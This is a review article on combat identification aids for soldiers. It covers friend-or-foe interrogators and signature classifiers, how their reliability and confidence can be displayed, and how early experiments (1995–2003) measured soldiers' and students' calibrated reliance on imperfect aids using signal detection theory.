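# Displaying reliability and confidence information in automated combat identification aids

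## What a combat identification aid can and cannot tell a soldier

Combat identification means working out whether a person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral before anyone fires at it. Soldiers do most of this with their eyes, their sights and their knowledge of where other units are. A combat identification aid is a device or program that also reports whether a target is friendly, hostile or unknown. Such aids are sometimes wrong and often give no identification, and armies expect this. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence treats target identification as one element of the problem, alongside knowledge of the battlefield and good procedures, because "no purely technical solution exists". Soldiers therefore have to decide how much to rely on the aid for each target.

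Most of the research imitates devices that grew out of the 1991 Persian Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, counted 148 American battle deaths in that war and attributed 35 of them, or 24 percent, to American fire. The figure shocked people, as military writers had usually assumed a rate of about 2 percent. They were probably wrong about earlier wars too, since the usable records from World War II, Korea and Vietnam give 12 percent or more of all casualties. Twenty-eight of the 35 died in vehicles, and the General Accounting Office's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) found that 61 percent of the incidents were between ground units. In one, American tanks fired at night on five other American tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles, killing six soldiers and wounding 25. Modern sights let a crew detect a vehicle at ranges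 where they cannot reliably identify it.

Misidentification often followed earlier mistakes, such as a navigation error or a missed radio message, so no identification device could have prevented all of these deaths. Aircraft had carried question-and-answer identification sets since World War II, but engineers were only beginning to develop equivalents for land vehicles. After trials at Fort Bliss, Texas, the US Army chose a radio system for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. In 1997 it contracted for a smaller one for troops on foot, the Combat Identification for the Dismounted Soldier system.

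### One interrogation, step by step

Both systems pair an interrogator, which sends a coded query, with a transponder, which answers it. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)* describes the sequence for a tank. The gunner puts the sight on a vehicle and fires the laser rangefinder, as in normal aiming. This triggers the interrogator, which sends an encrypted query through an antenna that points where the sight points. If the target has a working transponder, it sends back an encrypted answer. If the answer is valid, the interrogator gives the gunner a "friend" signal in the sight, over the intercom, or both. Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004) describes the signal as a flashing red dot and a spoken "Friend", given in less than a second at ranges up to 5,500 metres. If the answer is missing or invalid,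 the gunner gets "unknown" and has to rely on ordinary procedures.

The system's design affects how far a soldier can rely on its readings. Tank crews train to fire within ten seconds of first detecting a target, and good crews manage it in six, so even a one-second check takes up some of the time they have. The Army picked millimetre-wave radio because it passes through dust that would stop a laser, and a friendly vehicle can't answer a query it doesn't receive. Encryption guards against an enemy counterfeiting an answer to pass as a friend, or counterfeiting a query to make hidden American vehicles reveal themselves. It also requires units to keep distributing and loading fresh keys. A friendly crew with an out-of-date key would presumably show up as "unknown".

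The soldier's version splits the same job between rifle and helmet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New weapon system from Motorola determines friend or foe* describes an 11-ounce unit on the weapon with a laser interrogator and a radio receiver, and a helmet with laser detectors and a radio transmitter that sends the reply. The output is again "friend" or "unknown". The Army did not intend the device to be the only basis for opening fire, according to FAS's *Combat ID Dismounted Soldier*.

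Neither system came into general use. The Pentagon inspector general's audit, *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System*, gives a life-cycle cost of $918.5 million for the 16,414 vehicle units the Army wanted. Inside Defense reported that the inspector general urged the Army to halt production until it could show that the programme was affordable. The Pentagon scrapped the system in 2001. For the infantry system, contractors were to build 148 development sets before a planned purchase of about 45,000. In September 2003, soldiers and Marines spent nearly two weeks at Fort Benning, Georgia, testing a successor that also combined a laser query with a radio reply, according to Nextgov's *Lasers could reduce friendly fire incidents* (2003). Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) reported that ten years later the Army was still asking industry for small transponders and interrogators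 for infantry, and StrategyPage (2013) wrote that October that no ground force had adopted any of the devices. Researchers studying how soldiers would use such an aid have mostly had to simulate one.

### What "unknown" covers

A "friend" reading is strong evidence, because a false one would normally require an enemy to counterfeit an encrypted answer or get hold of the keys. "Unknown" is much weaker evidence, because it means only that no valid answer came back. The target may be an enemy, a civilian, a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or missing, or a friend the query did not reach. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, note that ordinary conditions such as bad weather and dust can disrupt these devices.

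How often friendly vehicles fail to answer an identification query depends as much on how many have been equipped as on how well the electronics work. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) noted that a question-and-answer system can identify only friends with compatible, working equipment. At that time the Army was estimating the cost of the vehicle system for 6,400 selected platforms in five and a third of its twelve active-duty divisions. The Pentagon's statement of its combat identification needs listed compatibility with allies as desirable but not required. Even with a flawless interrogator, a gunner would therefore have seen "unknown" for many American vehicles and most allied ones. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that such systems become useful only when virtually every friendly vehicle in the area carries one.

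The two readings of a single device differ in reliability, and one overall figure can hide the difference. When Raytheon announced a successor to the vehicle system in April 2003, it promised in a press release quoted by Airforce Technology that the system would identify friendly vehicles "with more than 98% accuracy". That may well be true of friends with transponders, but the figure doesn't measure what fraction of the vehicles that gave no answer were enemies, which a gunner looking at "unknown" would most like to know.

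How people respond when a target doesn't reply also depends on where they are. Sailors defending an aircraft carrier have to treat an unidentified aircraft as potentially hostile until something proves it friendly. A fighter pilot patrolling a wide area holds fire without positive evidence of an enemy. Ground troops under heavy pressure tend to act more like the carrier's sailors. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that most shooters would hesitate to fire just because a target didn't reply, but nobody had yet tested this judgement with soldiers using an aid that sometimes failed.

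A display can make the lack of a friendly response look more conclusive than it is. The simulated rifle device in Bryant and Smith's experiments showed a blue light for a friend and no light for "not-a-friend". The light is off whether the target is an enemy or the battery is flat. A rifle scope proposed later in Armed Forces Journal would read reflective tags on uniforms and show the word "UNKNOWN" in the crosshairs when the target wears none. That label is more accurate, but it is based on no better evidence than the unlit lamp.

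### Aids that classify the target

Another kind of aid needs no cooperation from the target. It measures the target's heat, sound, radio emissions or image and compares this signature with a stored library, and the result, as DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* puts it, characterises the target as potentially friend, foe or neutral. This supplies what an interrogator cannot, namely positive evidence that something is an enemy. (Maps that plot the reported positions of friendly units, known as blue-force tracking, are a different tool again. They locate friends, and the user still has to match a dot on the map to the figure in the sight.)

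A classifier can label a friend hostile or an enemy friendly. On test ranges in the early 1990s, a few percent of the targets that signature systems labelled hostile were friendly. Even a correct match to a type of tank or aircraft may not show which side it is on. In the Gulf War, Syrian troops on the American side drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

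Using both kinds of aid together can reduce the number of friends mistaken for enemies. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a hypothetical example in which a signature system classifies 10 percent of friends as hostile and a question-and-answer system fails to identify 10 percent of friends. If soldiers query every target that the first system classifies as hostile, both systems fail to identify only 1 percent of friends (10 percent of 10 percent). This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Battle damage can make them related, because the same hit may alter a tank's signature and disable its transponder.

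Because a signature can match a library more or less closely, a classifier can also attach a confidence to each target, which is its estimate of how likely that identification is to be right. An interrogator provides much less information, since it either received a valid answer or did not. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes a program that combines evidence from several sensors about distant targets and produces graded beliefs about what each one is. Farrell argues that such an aid must convey its uncertainty to the user. In Farrell's example, sensors are following an enemy craft and a civilian one, the two tracks cross, and when they separate it is no longer clear which is which. A user who sees only the old label "enemy" on one of them could make a catastrophic mistake.

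The confidence figure can mislead, depending on how the program calculates it. Farrell illustrates this with a known puzzle about two doctors. One thinks a headache is 99 percent likely to be a migraine and 1 percent likely to be a stroke, while the other thinks it is 99 percent likely to be allergies and 1 percent likely to be a stroke. Standard methods of combining evidence multiply the two opinions, which leaves 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, for stroke and nothing for the other two diagnoses. They then rescale the total to one, which makes stroke a certainty. Farrell's method omits the rescaling. It leaves stroke at 0.01 percent and assigns the other 99.99 percent to the possibility that the true answer is not on the list. Two sensors that strongly disagree about a vehicle could produce the same false certainty on a soldier's screen.

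### What the user can be shown

The simplest measure to disclose about an aid is its overall reliability, the share of all its reports that are correct. The predictive value of the current reading, for instance the probability that "unknown" means an enemy, is more useful to a soldier making a decision. Predictive value depends on how many friends and enemies are present as well as on the device, so the manufacturer cannot specify it in advance. Confidence information is more specific still, because it applies to one target and can change from one to the next.

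How to present the reliability figure is a separate choice. An instructor can give it in a briefing before the mission, which takes no attention during the engagement, but soldiers have to remember the figure and it may be out of date by the time they need it. A display can show a number, a word such as "likely", or a graphic. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes a graphic that degrades as reliability falls, and two places to put it. In an integrated display, the reliability information is part of the identification signal, so the user always sees both together. In a separated display, it appears beside the signal, and the user has to look at both and combine them, possibly within the six seconds a good tank crew takes to fire.

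### Trust and reliance

Research on these aids distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the user's attitude towards the aid, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how far the user's decisions follow the aid, and researchers measure this from behaviour. A soldier may report little trust in an aid and still rely on it, for example by shooting whenever it fails to show "friend".

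Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the aid's actual accuracy, by about the right amount. Misuse means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and disuse means relying on it less. A soldier using an interrogator can do both. Firing on every "unknown" when many of them are friends is misuse, and overriding a dependable "friend" signal because the figure looks wrong is disuse. An effective confidence display would therefore sometimes have to lower trust, so raising trust across the board is a poor goal. The US Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, as Mezzacappa et al. (2025) summarise it, nonetheless aims to ensure "warfighter trust", partly through algorithm confidence metrics.

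Does showing people an aid's reliability, or its confidence in each identification, lead them to rely on the aid about as much as its accuracy warrants? If so, which ways of presenting this information work best, and do people still use the information when they are busy with another task?

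## How much reliance a known reliability justifies

To judge whether a soldier relies on an aid too much or too little, researchers need a figure for the right amount. That figure depends on the aid, how many of the people in front of the soldier are enemies, how well the soldier can tell friends from enemies unaided, and how much worse it is to shoot a friend than to spare an enemy.

### What "unknown" is worth

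Suppose a soldier with a rifle-mounted interrogator will meet 50 friends and 50 enemies. No enemy can produce a valid answer, so the interrogator labels all 50 enemies "unknown". If the transponders fail on half the friends, it also labels 25 friends "unknown", and 50 of the 75 people with that label are enemies, or 67 percent. If the transponders fail on only a fifth of the friends, 50 of the 60 people labeled "unknown" are enemies, or 83 percent. These percentages are the predictive values of "unknown" at the two failure rates.

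If the soldier uses the better device in an area with 90 friends and 10 enemies, a fifth of the friends, 18 people, still fail to answer. "Unknown" then means enemy in only 10 of 28 cases, or 36 percent, even though the device is the same. A soldier who remembers 83 percent from a briefing, or reads it off a display that nobody has updated, will think an unanswered query is more than twice as likely to mean an enemy as it is. Overall reliability falls much less, so it gives little indication of the problem. If "unknown" counts as "enemy", the device is right about 90 of the 100 people in the first area and 82 in the second.

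The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The device shows "unknown" for every enemy and for a fifth of friends, so an "unknown" multiplies the odds that a target is an enemy by five. Even odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent, and odds of 10 to 90 become 50 to 90, or 36 percent. For the worse device the multiplier is two. A manufacturer could in principle measure the multiplier on a test range, although it would change if units let their equipment fall into disrepair. The starting odds have to come from somebody who knows the area. A display that shows a single predictive value incorporates both the multiplier and the starting odds.

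### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The soldier can also see the target. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures separately how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart and how readily the person gives one answer over the other. Shooting an enemy counts as a hit and shooting a friend as a false alarm. The theory assumes that each target's clothing, weapon and movements give some amount of evidence that it is an enemy, and that enemies give more on average. The amounts for friends and for enemies follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, so some friends look more hostile than some enemies.

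Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence above which the person shoots, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A researcher can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A soldier with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of zero shoots 77 percent of enemies and 23 percent of friends. If the same soldier lowers the criterion to −0.46, the figures rise to 89 and 39 percent. The soldier is now more willing to shoot but no better or worse at telling enemies from friends, so d′ is still 1.5.

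The criterion can also be expressed as β, which is how many times more likely the evidence at the cut-off must be to come from an enemy than from a friend. With the two equal bell curves, c = ln β / d′. Both measures are called "response bias", and researchers do not always distinguish them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of mine detection, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) label the formula for c as β.

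### The best criterion after an "unknown"

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the criterion that earns the most, or costs the least, over many decisions. For a person with an aid, the probabilities in it are those that hold once the aid has given its reading. Applied to a target that reads "unknown", it becomes:

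β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

With the worse device in the evenly mixed area, a third of the "unknown" targets are friends and two-thirds are enemies, so the first ratio is 0.5. If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is also 0.5, and the best c for a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 is ln 0.5 / 1.5, or −0.46. The better device lowers the ratio to 0.2 and the best c to −1.07. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, every β is four times as large.

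| Friends and enemies | Friends who fail to answer | "Unknown" means enemy | Best c, equal costs | Best c, friend costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | half | 67% | −0.46 | +0.46 |
| 50 and 50 | a fifth | 83% | −1.07 | −0.15 |
| 90 and 10 | a fifth | 36% | +0.39 | +1.32 |

None of these amounts to shooting at every "unknown". With the worse device, if both kinds of error count equally, a soldier who did that would make 25 mistakes among the 75 targets, all of them shots at friends. A soldier who ignored the reading and kept c at zero would make 17 mistakes on average, and one who used the best criterion would make about 15. With the better device, the corresponding figures among 60 targets are 10, 14 and 8, so the soldier's own eyesight adds less when the device is better.

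In the equal-cost column, a soldier using the criterion of −1.07 shoots about six of the ten friends whose transponders failed. That policy is best only if killing a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad. If killing a friend is four times as bad, the best policy shoots fewer than three of the ten friends and spares about nine of the 50 enemies, compared with two under the equal-cost policy. An order to hold fire without positive identification treats killing a friend as many times worse than sparing an enemy. Judging whether a soldier misuses an aid therefore requires first deciding how bad each error is relative to the other.

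Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, derives the same threshold for air defence and leaves the costs to commanders, who would have to weigh such things as the payloads of attacking aircraft and the political damage of shooting down a friendly one. Ralston's example uses invented figures and combines four sources of evidence: a question-and-answer system, a signature sensor, a visual observer and a data network. When 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, the assumed costs justify calling one "hostile" only if the combined evidence is at least 81 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. The strongest evidence of a hostile aircraft, no reply to the query and "hostile" from the other three sources, gives a ratio of 2.25 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 270. The rule identifies only 13 percent of the hostile aircraft, but it mislabels fewer than one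 in a thousand friendly ones.

If 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the threshold rises elevenfold to 891. Although the sensors are as good as before, no combination of their readings reaches this threshold, so the rule with the lowest expected loss is never to declare anything hostile.

### Measuring reliance by the shift

Researchers can use the formula to measure reliance from behaviour. Someone who ignores the aid uses the same criterion whatever it reads and however reliable it is, while someone who relies on it demands less evidence before shooting at an "unknown" when that reading is a better sign of an enemy. Bryant reports that the Canadian project adopted this approach because its literature review had found weaknesses in earlier measures of reliance. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands set out the method in 2008, in a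 paper on choosing among ways to analyse reliance, and used it in an experiment with a simulated rifle-mounted aid. They compared the observed response bias with the best one for each condition. A person whose criterion after an "unknown" is lower than the best one is relying on that reading too much, and a higher criterion means too little reliance.

The shift in criterion between two conditions is easier to interpret than either criterion alone, because the relative weight of the two errors cancels out. In the worked example, the best c falls by 0.61 when the failure rate drops from a half to a fifth, whether the errors are weighted equally (−0.46 to −1.07) or shooting a friend is weighted four times as heavily as missing an enemy (+0.46 to −0.15). Experimenters can award points for hits and deduct them for false alarms, but they can't be sure that a participant who dislikes shooting friends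 will weigh the two as the points do. The right shift is still the same as long as the participant's own weighting doesn't change between conditions.

The appropriate shift in a participant's response criterion depends on how well that person can tell friend from foe without the aid, measured as d′. The shift is 0.92 for a person with a d′ of 1 and 0.31 for a person with a d′ of 3, because people with a lower d′ have more to gain from the aid. A researcher who expected the same shift from everyone would wrongly conclude that participants with a high d′ distrusted the aid.

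The method also assumes that participants know roughly how many targets are enemies, that the two bell curves have the same width, and that friends with failed transponders look like any other friends. It needs many trials, because if the aid reads "unknown" for only ten friends, shooting seven of them instead of six lowers c by 0.14, nearly a quarter of the shift the experiment is designed to detect. The researcher has to calculate the criterion separately for each reading, because a "friend" signal that no enemy can counterfeit makes the best β infinite, and mixing those targets with the "unknown" ones would combine two quite different decisions.

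Douer and Meyer distinguish compliance, a person's response to an alarm, from reliance, the response to an aid's silence, such as assuming that all is well when a smoke detector is silent. These terms fit an interrogator poorly because its silence is the closest thing it has to an alarm. Combat identification researchers generally use "reliance" for both responses.

### Sluggish beta

In signal detection experiments without any aid, participants usually shift their criterion in the right direction when the share of signals or the payoffs change, but by less than the optimal amount. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta".

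Douer and Meyer found much the same with an aid in a non-combat task. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, helped by a red or green light from an automatic classifier. The experimenters set the overlap in length between defective and sound items so that half the students could tell them apart with a d′ of about 1 and the other half with a d′ of about 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak classifier (d′ of 1) and a strong one (d′ of 2.3). The experimenters measured the gap between the cut-off a student used after a green light and the one used after a red light.

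Students with the harder rectangles should have separated their cut-offs by 1.6 with the weak classifier and 3.9 with the strong one, but they separated them by only 1.2 and 2.0. Students with the easier rectangles matched the best gap of 0.7 with the weak classifier but reached only 1.1 of the 1.7 that the strong one justified. The shortfall was largest among students with the harder rectangles and the strong classifier, which was much better at the task than they were. Their combined d′ was 2.0, below the 2.3 that the classifier achieved alone, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

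The instructions mentioned only that the two classifiers might differ in accuracy, and students had to learn how accurate each one was from feedback over 100 trials. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from not knowing the reliability, and telling people the reliability should fix that part. It might not fix the rest, which may come from the usual tendency to adjust the criterion too little. Adjusting too little also causes few extra mistakes. In the combat example, a soldier who moves only halfway from zero to the best criterion of −1.07 makes about nine mistakes among 60 "unknown" targets, compared with eight under the best policy, and few people would notice that difference from experience.

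In experiments on combat identification aids, a group whose criterion falls short of the best one may therefore distrust the aid or may be sluggish in adjusting its criterion, and the shortfall alone does not show which. Comparing people who know the aid's reliability with people who do not is safer, because both groups should be about equally sluggish.

### Agreement, switching and questionnaires

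The simplest alternative is to count how often the person's decision matches the aid's, but two fairly accurate sources will often agree even if neither influences the other. If the soldier with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of zero never looks at the device, the soldier's decisions in the evenly mixed area will still match its readings (with "unknown" counted as "enemy") for 64 of 100 targets when half the friends fail to answer, and for 72 when a fifth do. Agreement rises by eight points without any reliance, because the device is more accurate. An experimenter could subtract the agreement expected by chance, but would need to know how well the person does unaided.

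In other experiments, participants make a decision, then see the aid's answer and can change their minds. A switch is good evidence that the aid influenced that decision, but the raw switching rate doesn't show whether participants switched as often as they should have. Suppose our soldier first judges each target by eye, with a criterion of zero, and then learns that the device reads "unknown" for some of the targets judged friendly. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the soldier should change about 32 percent of those judgements with the worse device and about 71 percent with the better one. A switching rate of 50 percent would therefore be misuse of the worse device and disuse of the better one. The procedure also differs from a real engagement, in which the reading arrives while the soldier is still looking at the target. People who have already committed to an answer may be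 reluctant to change it.

Questionnaires measure trust instead of reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance especially when a system is too complicated for its users to understand fully. Trust is therefore worth measuring as a possible cause of misuse or disuse, but there is no correct score to compare a five out of seven with. Scores from different studies may not be comparable either, given the "multitude of measures" that Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) set out to review in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

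Asking participants to estimate how often "unknown" means enemy can help locate a mistake, because the question has a correct answer. A soldier who says 50 percent when the true figure is 83 percent misjudges the aid. One who says 83 percent but still barely lowers the criterion knows the correct figure and isn't acting on it, so showing that soldier the figure again is unlikely to help.

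## The first experiments with imperfect aids, 1995 to 2003

Early experiments tested whether a combat identification aid helped, and later ones tested how people used an aid that was sometimes wrong. In 1995 Karsh, Walrath, Swoboda and Pillalamarri, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how readings from the vehicle system affected identification time and errors in a simulated tank engagement. These measures show how well the gunner and the device do together, but not how much the gunner relies on the device. A gunner who fires at every "unknown" and kills some friends can make as many errors as one who looks hard at each "unknown" and lets some enemies go. To study reliance, an experimenter has to vary the aid's accuracy and see whether people's decisions change with it.

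### Students looking for a hidden soldier

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and the others had a program that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The researchers had the Army's interrogators in mind, but the task was detection, since the soldier was neither friend nor enemy.

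*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second. The researchers told the students that a computer routine scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The routine then showed either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. The students answered without a time limit and rated their confidence in each answer. The instructions described missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there as equally serious errors.

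Each aided student worked with a program at only one level of reliability and learned that level early in the task. About half the slides contained a soldier, so if the program's errors were evenly split, a "present" answer multiplied the odds of a soldier by nine with the best program and by only one and a half with the worst. Students with the best program should therefore have given its answers far more weight, but reliance was about the same at all three levels.

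The paper also reported that misuse was more common than disuse, at 0.27 against 0.13. Misuse was defined as the student's error rate on slides where the program was wrong, and disuse as the error rate where it was right. The error rate was calculated from the confidence ratings, and is roughly the chance that a student would be more confident that a soldier was in an empty slide than in an occupied one. A student who always copied the program would score 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse, while one who ignored it would score about the same on both, provided the program was no more likely to be wrong on the harder slides.

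The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 is good evidence that the program influenced the students, but much weaker evidence that they relied on it too much, because any influence makes the first number higher than the second. A person who misjudges 20 percent of slides when working alone, and then copies a program that misjudges 10 percent, would halve their errors and still get the worst possible misuse score. Whether reliance is excessive depends on how the program's accuracy compares with the person's own, which these two rates don't measure. More importantly here, reliance stayed flat while the programs' reliability ranged from 60 to 90 percent. If students used the same approach with all three programs, it can't have been the right one for all of them.

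This experiment varied the program's accuracy and the students' knowledge of that accuracy together. Students with the 90 percent program had a better aid and knew it was better, but they did not rely on it more. No group used the same programs without hearing the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether hearing it had no effect or whether students who weren't told would have behaved even less sensibly.

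Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that the timing of the information might explain why reliability did not matter. A percentage heard at the start is easy to forget by the two-hundredth slide, and they thought that continual information, such as feedback after every trial, might have made reliability matter. Another possible reason is that each student used only one program and had nothing to compare it with. The report cites flight-simulation experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing two other jobs by hand. People relied too much on the system whether it was steadily right 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent of the time, but they watched it more carefully when it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

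The researchers theorized that people compare the aid's reliability with their own, and that making the aid more reliable doesn't help until it seems better than the person using it. They also expected people to overestimate their own reliability. If they are right, users need to know how reliable they are themselves, as well as how reliable the aid is. Someone who believes they are right 85 percent of the time, but is actually right 65 percent of the time, will take an aid's 75 percent reliability as a reason to ignore it.

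### Showing people the score

The same group had already tried telling people how many errors both they and the program had made. In experiments from 1999, which Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, students judged each slide and rated their confidence before they saw the program's answer. After 200 slides, the researchers told some of them both error counts. The students then chose whether their own decisions or the program's would count on ten randomly chosen trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Of the students who had learned that the program was far better than they were, 81 percent still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent ignored a program that had made half as many errors as they had.

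This is the earliest evidence in this line of work that people can know how accurate an aid is and still not act on that knowledge. The choice cost students little, though. A student who erred on 20 percent of slides and chose their own answers over those of a program that erred on 10 percent lost an average of one correct answer per ten slides, or 50 cents. Some students may have thought the satisfaction of being paid for their own work was worth that much, and one wrote that it seemed more "fair". But nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the program less than they trusted themselves.

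Betting on a batch of trials is also quite different from deciding about one target. People who bet must accept all of the program's answers or none, whereas it usually makes sense for a soldier to combine the aid's reading with what the soldier can see.

The authors interpret the two sets of results as showing that people misuse an aid that answers before they do and disuse one that answers afterwards. The comparison is shaky because the two experiments measured different things. The first used error rates that would show more misuse than disuse for almost anyone who paid attention to the program, and the second used a single all-or-nothing choice. The order of the answers may well matter, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

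In a 2000 study with the same slides, the group found that giving students more feedback reduced disuse. Students were told about the program's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. This feedback differs from a reliability display because it comes after the decision and describes the past. It also requires someone who knows the right answers, as the experimenter does, but a soldier often won't find out whether the figure that gave no reply was an enemy.

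In one of the 1999 experiments, the researchers told students only that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make on the next 200 slides. Students who expected help from a program predicted 14 errors on average (93 percent accuracy), while those who expected a previous participant's answers predicted 46 (77 percent). The first group's estimate was higher than the reliability of the best program in the 2001 experiment. A vague warning that a device can fail therefore seems to leave people expecting too much of it, at least before they have used it, and telling them its actual reliability would lower their expectations.

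Dzindolet and colleagues doubted that any of this would carry over to combat, where mistakes are so serious that soldiers might insist on judging for themselves. They cited interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems, and suggested that in combat misuse "may not exist at all". They called for experiments in conditions closer to combat.

### Twelve soldiers on a rifle range

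*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports an experiment in which twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles at pop-up targets. It took place at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October and November 2002. Each target appeared 75 to 200 metres away for three to four seconds or until a bullet hit it. Friendly targets wore the Army's standard camouflage, and enemy targets wore a "tiger stripe" pattern from the Vietnam era. To query a target, a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and then heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset.

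Each soldier shot under nine conditions, which combined three light levels with three aid options. Each condition had ten enemies and five friends. Goggles let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, the last being close to dusk. The soldier had no aid, an aid that recognised all five friends, or an aid that recognised three of them and labelled the other two "unknown". Kogler called the first aid 100 percent reliable and the second 60 percent reliable. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to keep shots at friends to a minimum.

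Before each scenario, the soldiers heard which of the three conditions they would face. Kogler had added these instructions after comments from participants in a pilot test. As with the students, no group used the imperfect aid without knowing it was imperfect.

Without an aid, the soldiers shot 83 of the 180 friends they saw. With the 60 percent aid they shot 38, and with the perfect aid they shot none. The counts in Kogler's appendix can also be used to examine the two friends per scenario whom the 60 percent aid failed to recognise.

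| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | As a share of the friends the 60% aid called "unknown" | Friends shot, 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 24 (71%) | 0 of 60 |

The fourth column is based on the assumption that nobody fired after hearing "friend". This is very probably true, because the soldiers shot none of the 180 friends that the perfect aid recognised, and no soldier shot more than two friends in any scenario with the 60 percent aid.

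Kogler concluded that in poor light the soldiers relied on the 60 percent aid and shot friends because it had called them "unknown", and described this as consistent with misuse. The table gives only weak support for that. In the darkest goggles the soldiers shot 71 percent of the friends the aid called "unknown", but without any aid they shot 68 percent of all friends, so the darkness accounts for nearly all of those shootings. The 60 percent aid protected the friends it recognised and left the others in about as much danger as they were without it. Kogler also warned that a less reliable system might increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it, but in this experiment the 60 percent aid cut the number of friends shot by at least 45 percent in every kind of goggles.

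If anything, the soldiers seem to have relied on "unknown" too little, not too much. Two-thirds of the targets were enemies, so the odds of an enemy were 2 to 1 before any query. The weaker aid said "unknown" for all ten enemies and two of the five friends, which raised the odds to 5 to 1. For people who told the targets apart about as well as these soldiers did (a d′ of roughly 1.2, pooled across all soldiers and all three goggles), that change justifies lowering the criterion by about 0.8, but the soldiers lowered theirs by only about 0.1. The estimate is rough, because it rests on only 72 friends that the aid called "unknown" and because some of the enemies the soldiers missed may have dropped out of sight too soon. The small shift could reflect distrust of the aid, people's usual tendency to adjust their criterion too little, or a strong reluctance to shoot friends that the aid's reading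 strengthened further.

The 60 percent figure the soldiers heard may have contributed. It was the share of friends that the aid recognised. If "unknown" is counted as "enemy", the aid was right about 13 of 15 targets, or 87 percent. An "unknown" reading meant an enemy 83 percent of the time, and a "friend" reading was always right. A soldier who took "60 percent reliable" to mean that four readings in ten were wrong would have underrated both readings, especially "friend". Yet the soldiers seem to have obeyed every "friend" signal, so they either understood how the aid could fail or ignored the percentage when they heard that word.

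The soldiers' own reports are consistent with a mild response to reliability. After each scenario, Kogler asked how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. On average, they gave their eyes a 41 percent share with the 60 percent reliable aid and 31 percent with the perfect one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but an experiment with twelve people could easily fail to confirm a real difference. Light mattered more, and the share they gave to their eyes fell from 53 percent in the clearest goggles to 18 percent in the darkest. The soldiers evidently adjusted more to how well they could see, which they could judge for themselves at the time, than to a reliability figure they had been told a few minutes earlier.

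Using an aid did not noticeably slow the soldiers or make them miss more enemies. They missed 9 percent of enemies with the perfect aid, about 12 percent with the weaker one and 13 percent with none, and these differences could be due to chance. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy with an aid, including 1.9 seconds for the query, and 3.4 seconds without one. Kogler inferred that the aid's reading sped up the rest of the decision. Targets stayed up for only three or four seconds, so very slow shots could not have counted, which limits what the comparison of times can show. It does show that soldiers with nothing else to do had time to query, and they queried nearly every target. Kogler recorded query times for 1,025 of the 1,080 targets they faced with an aid. Later experiments examined what happens when people are busier.

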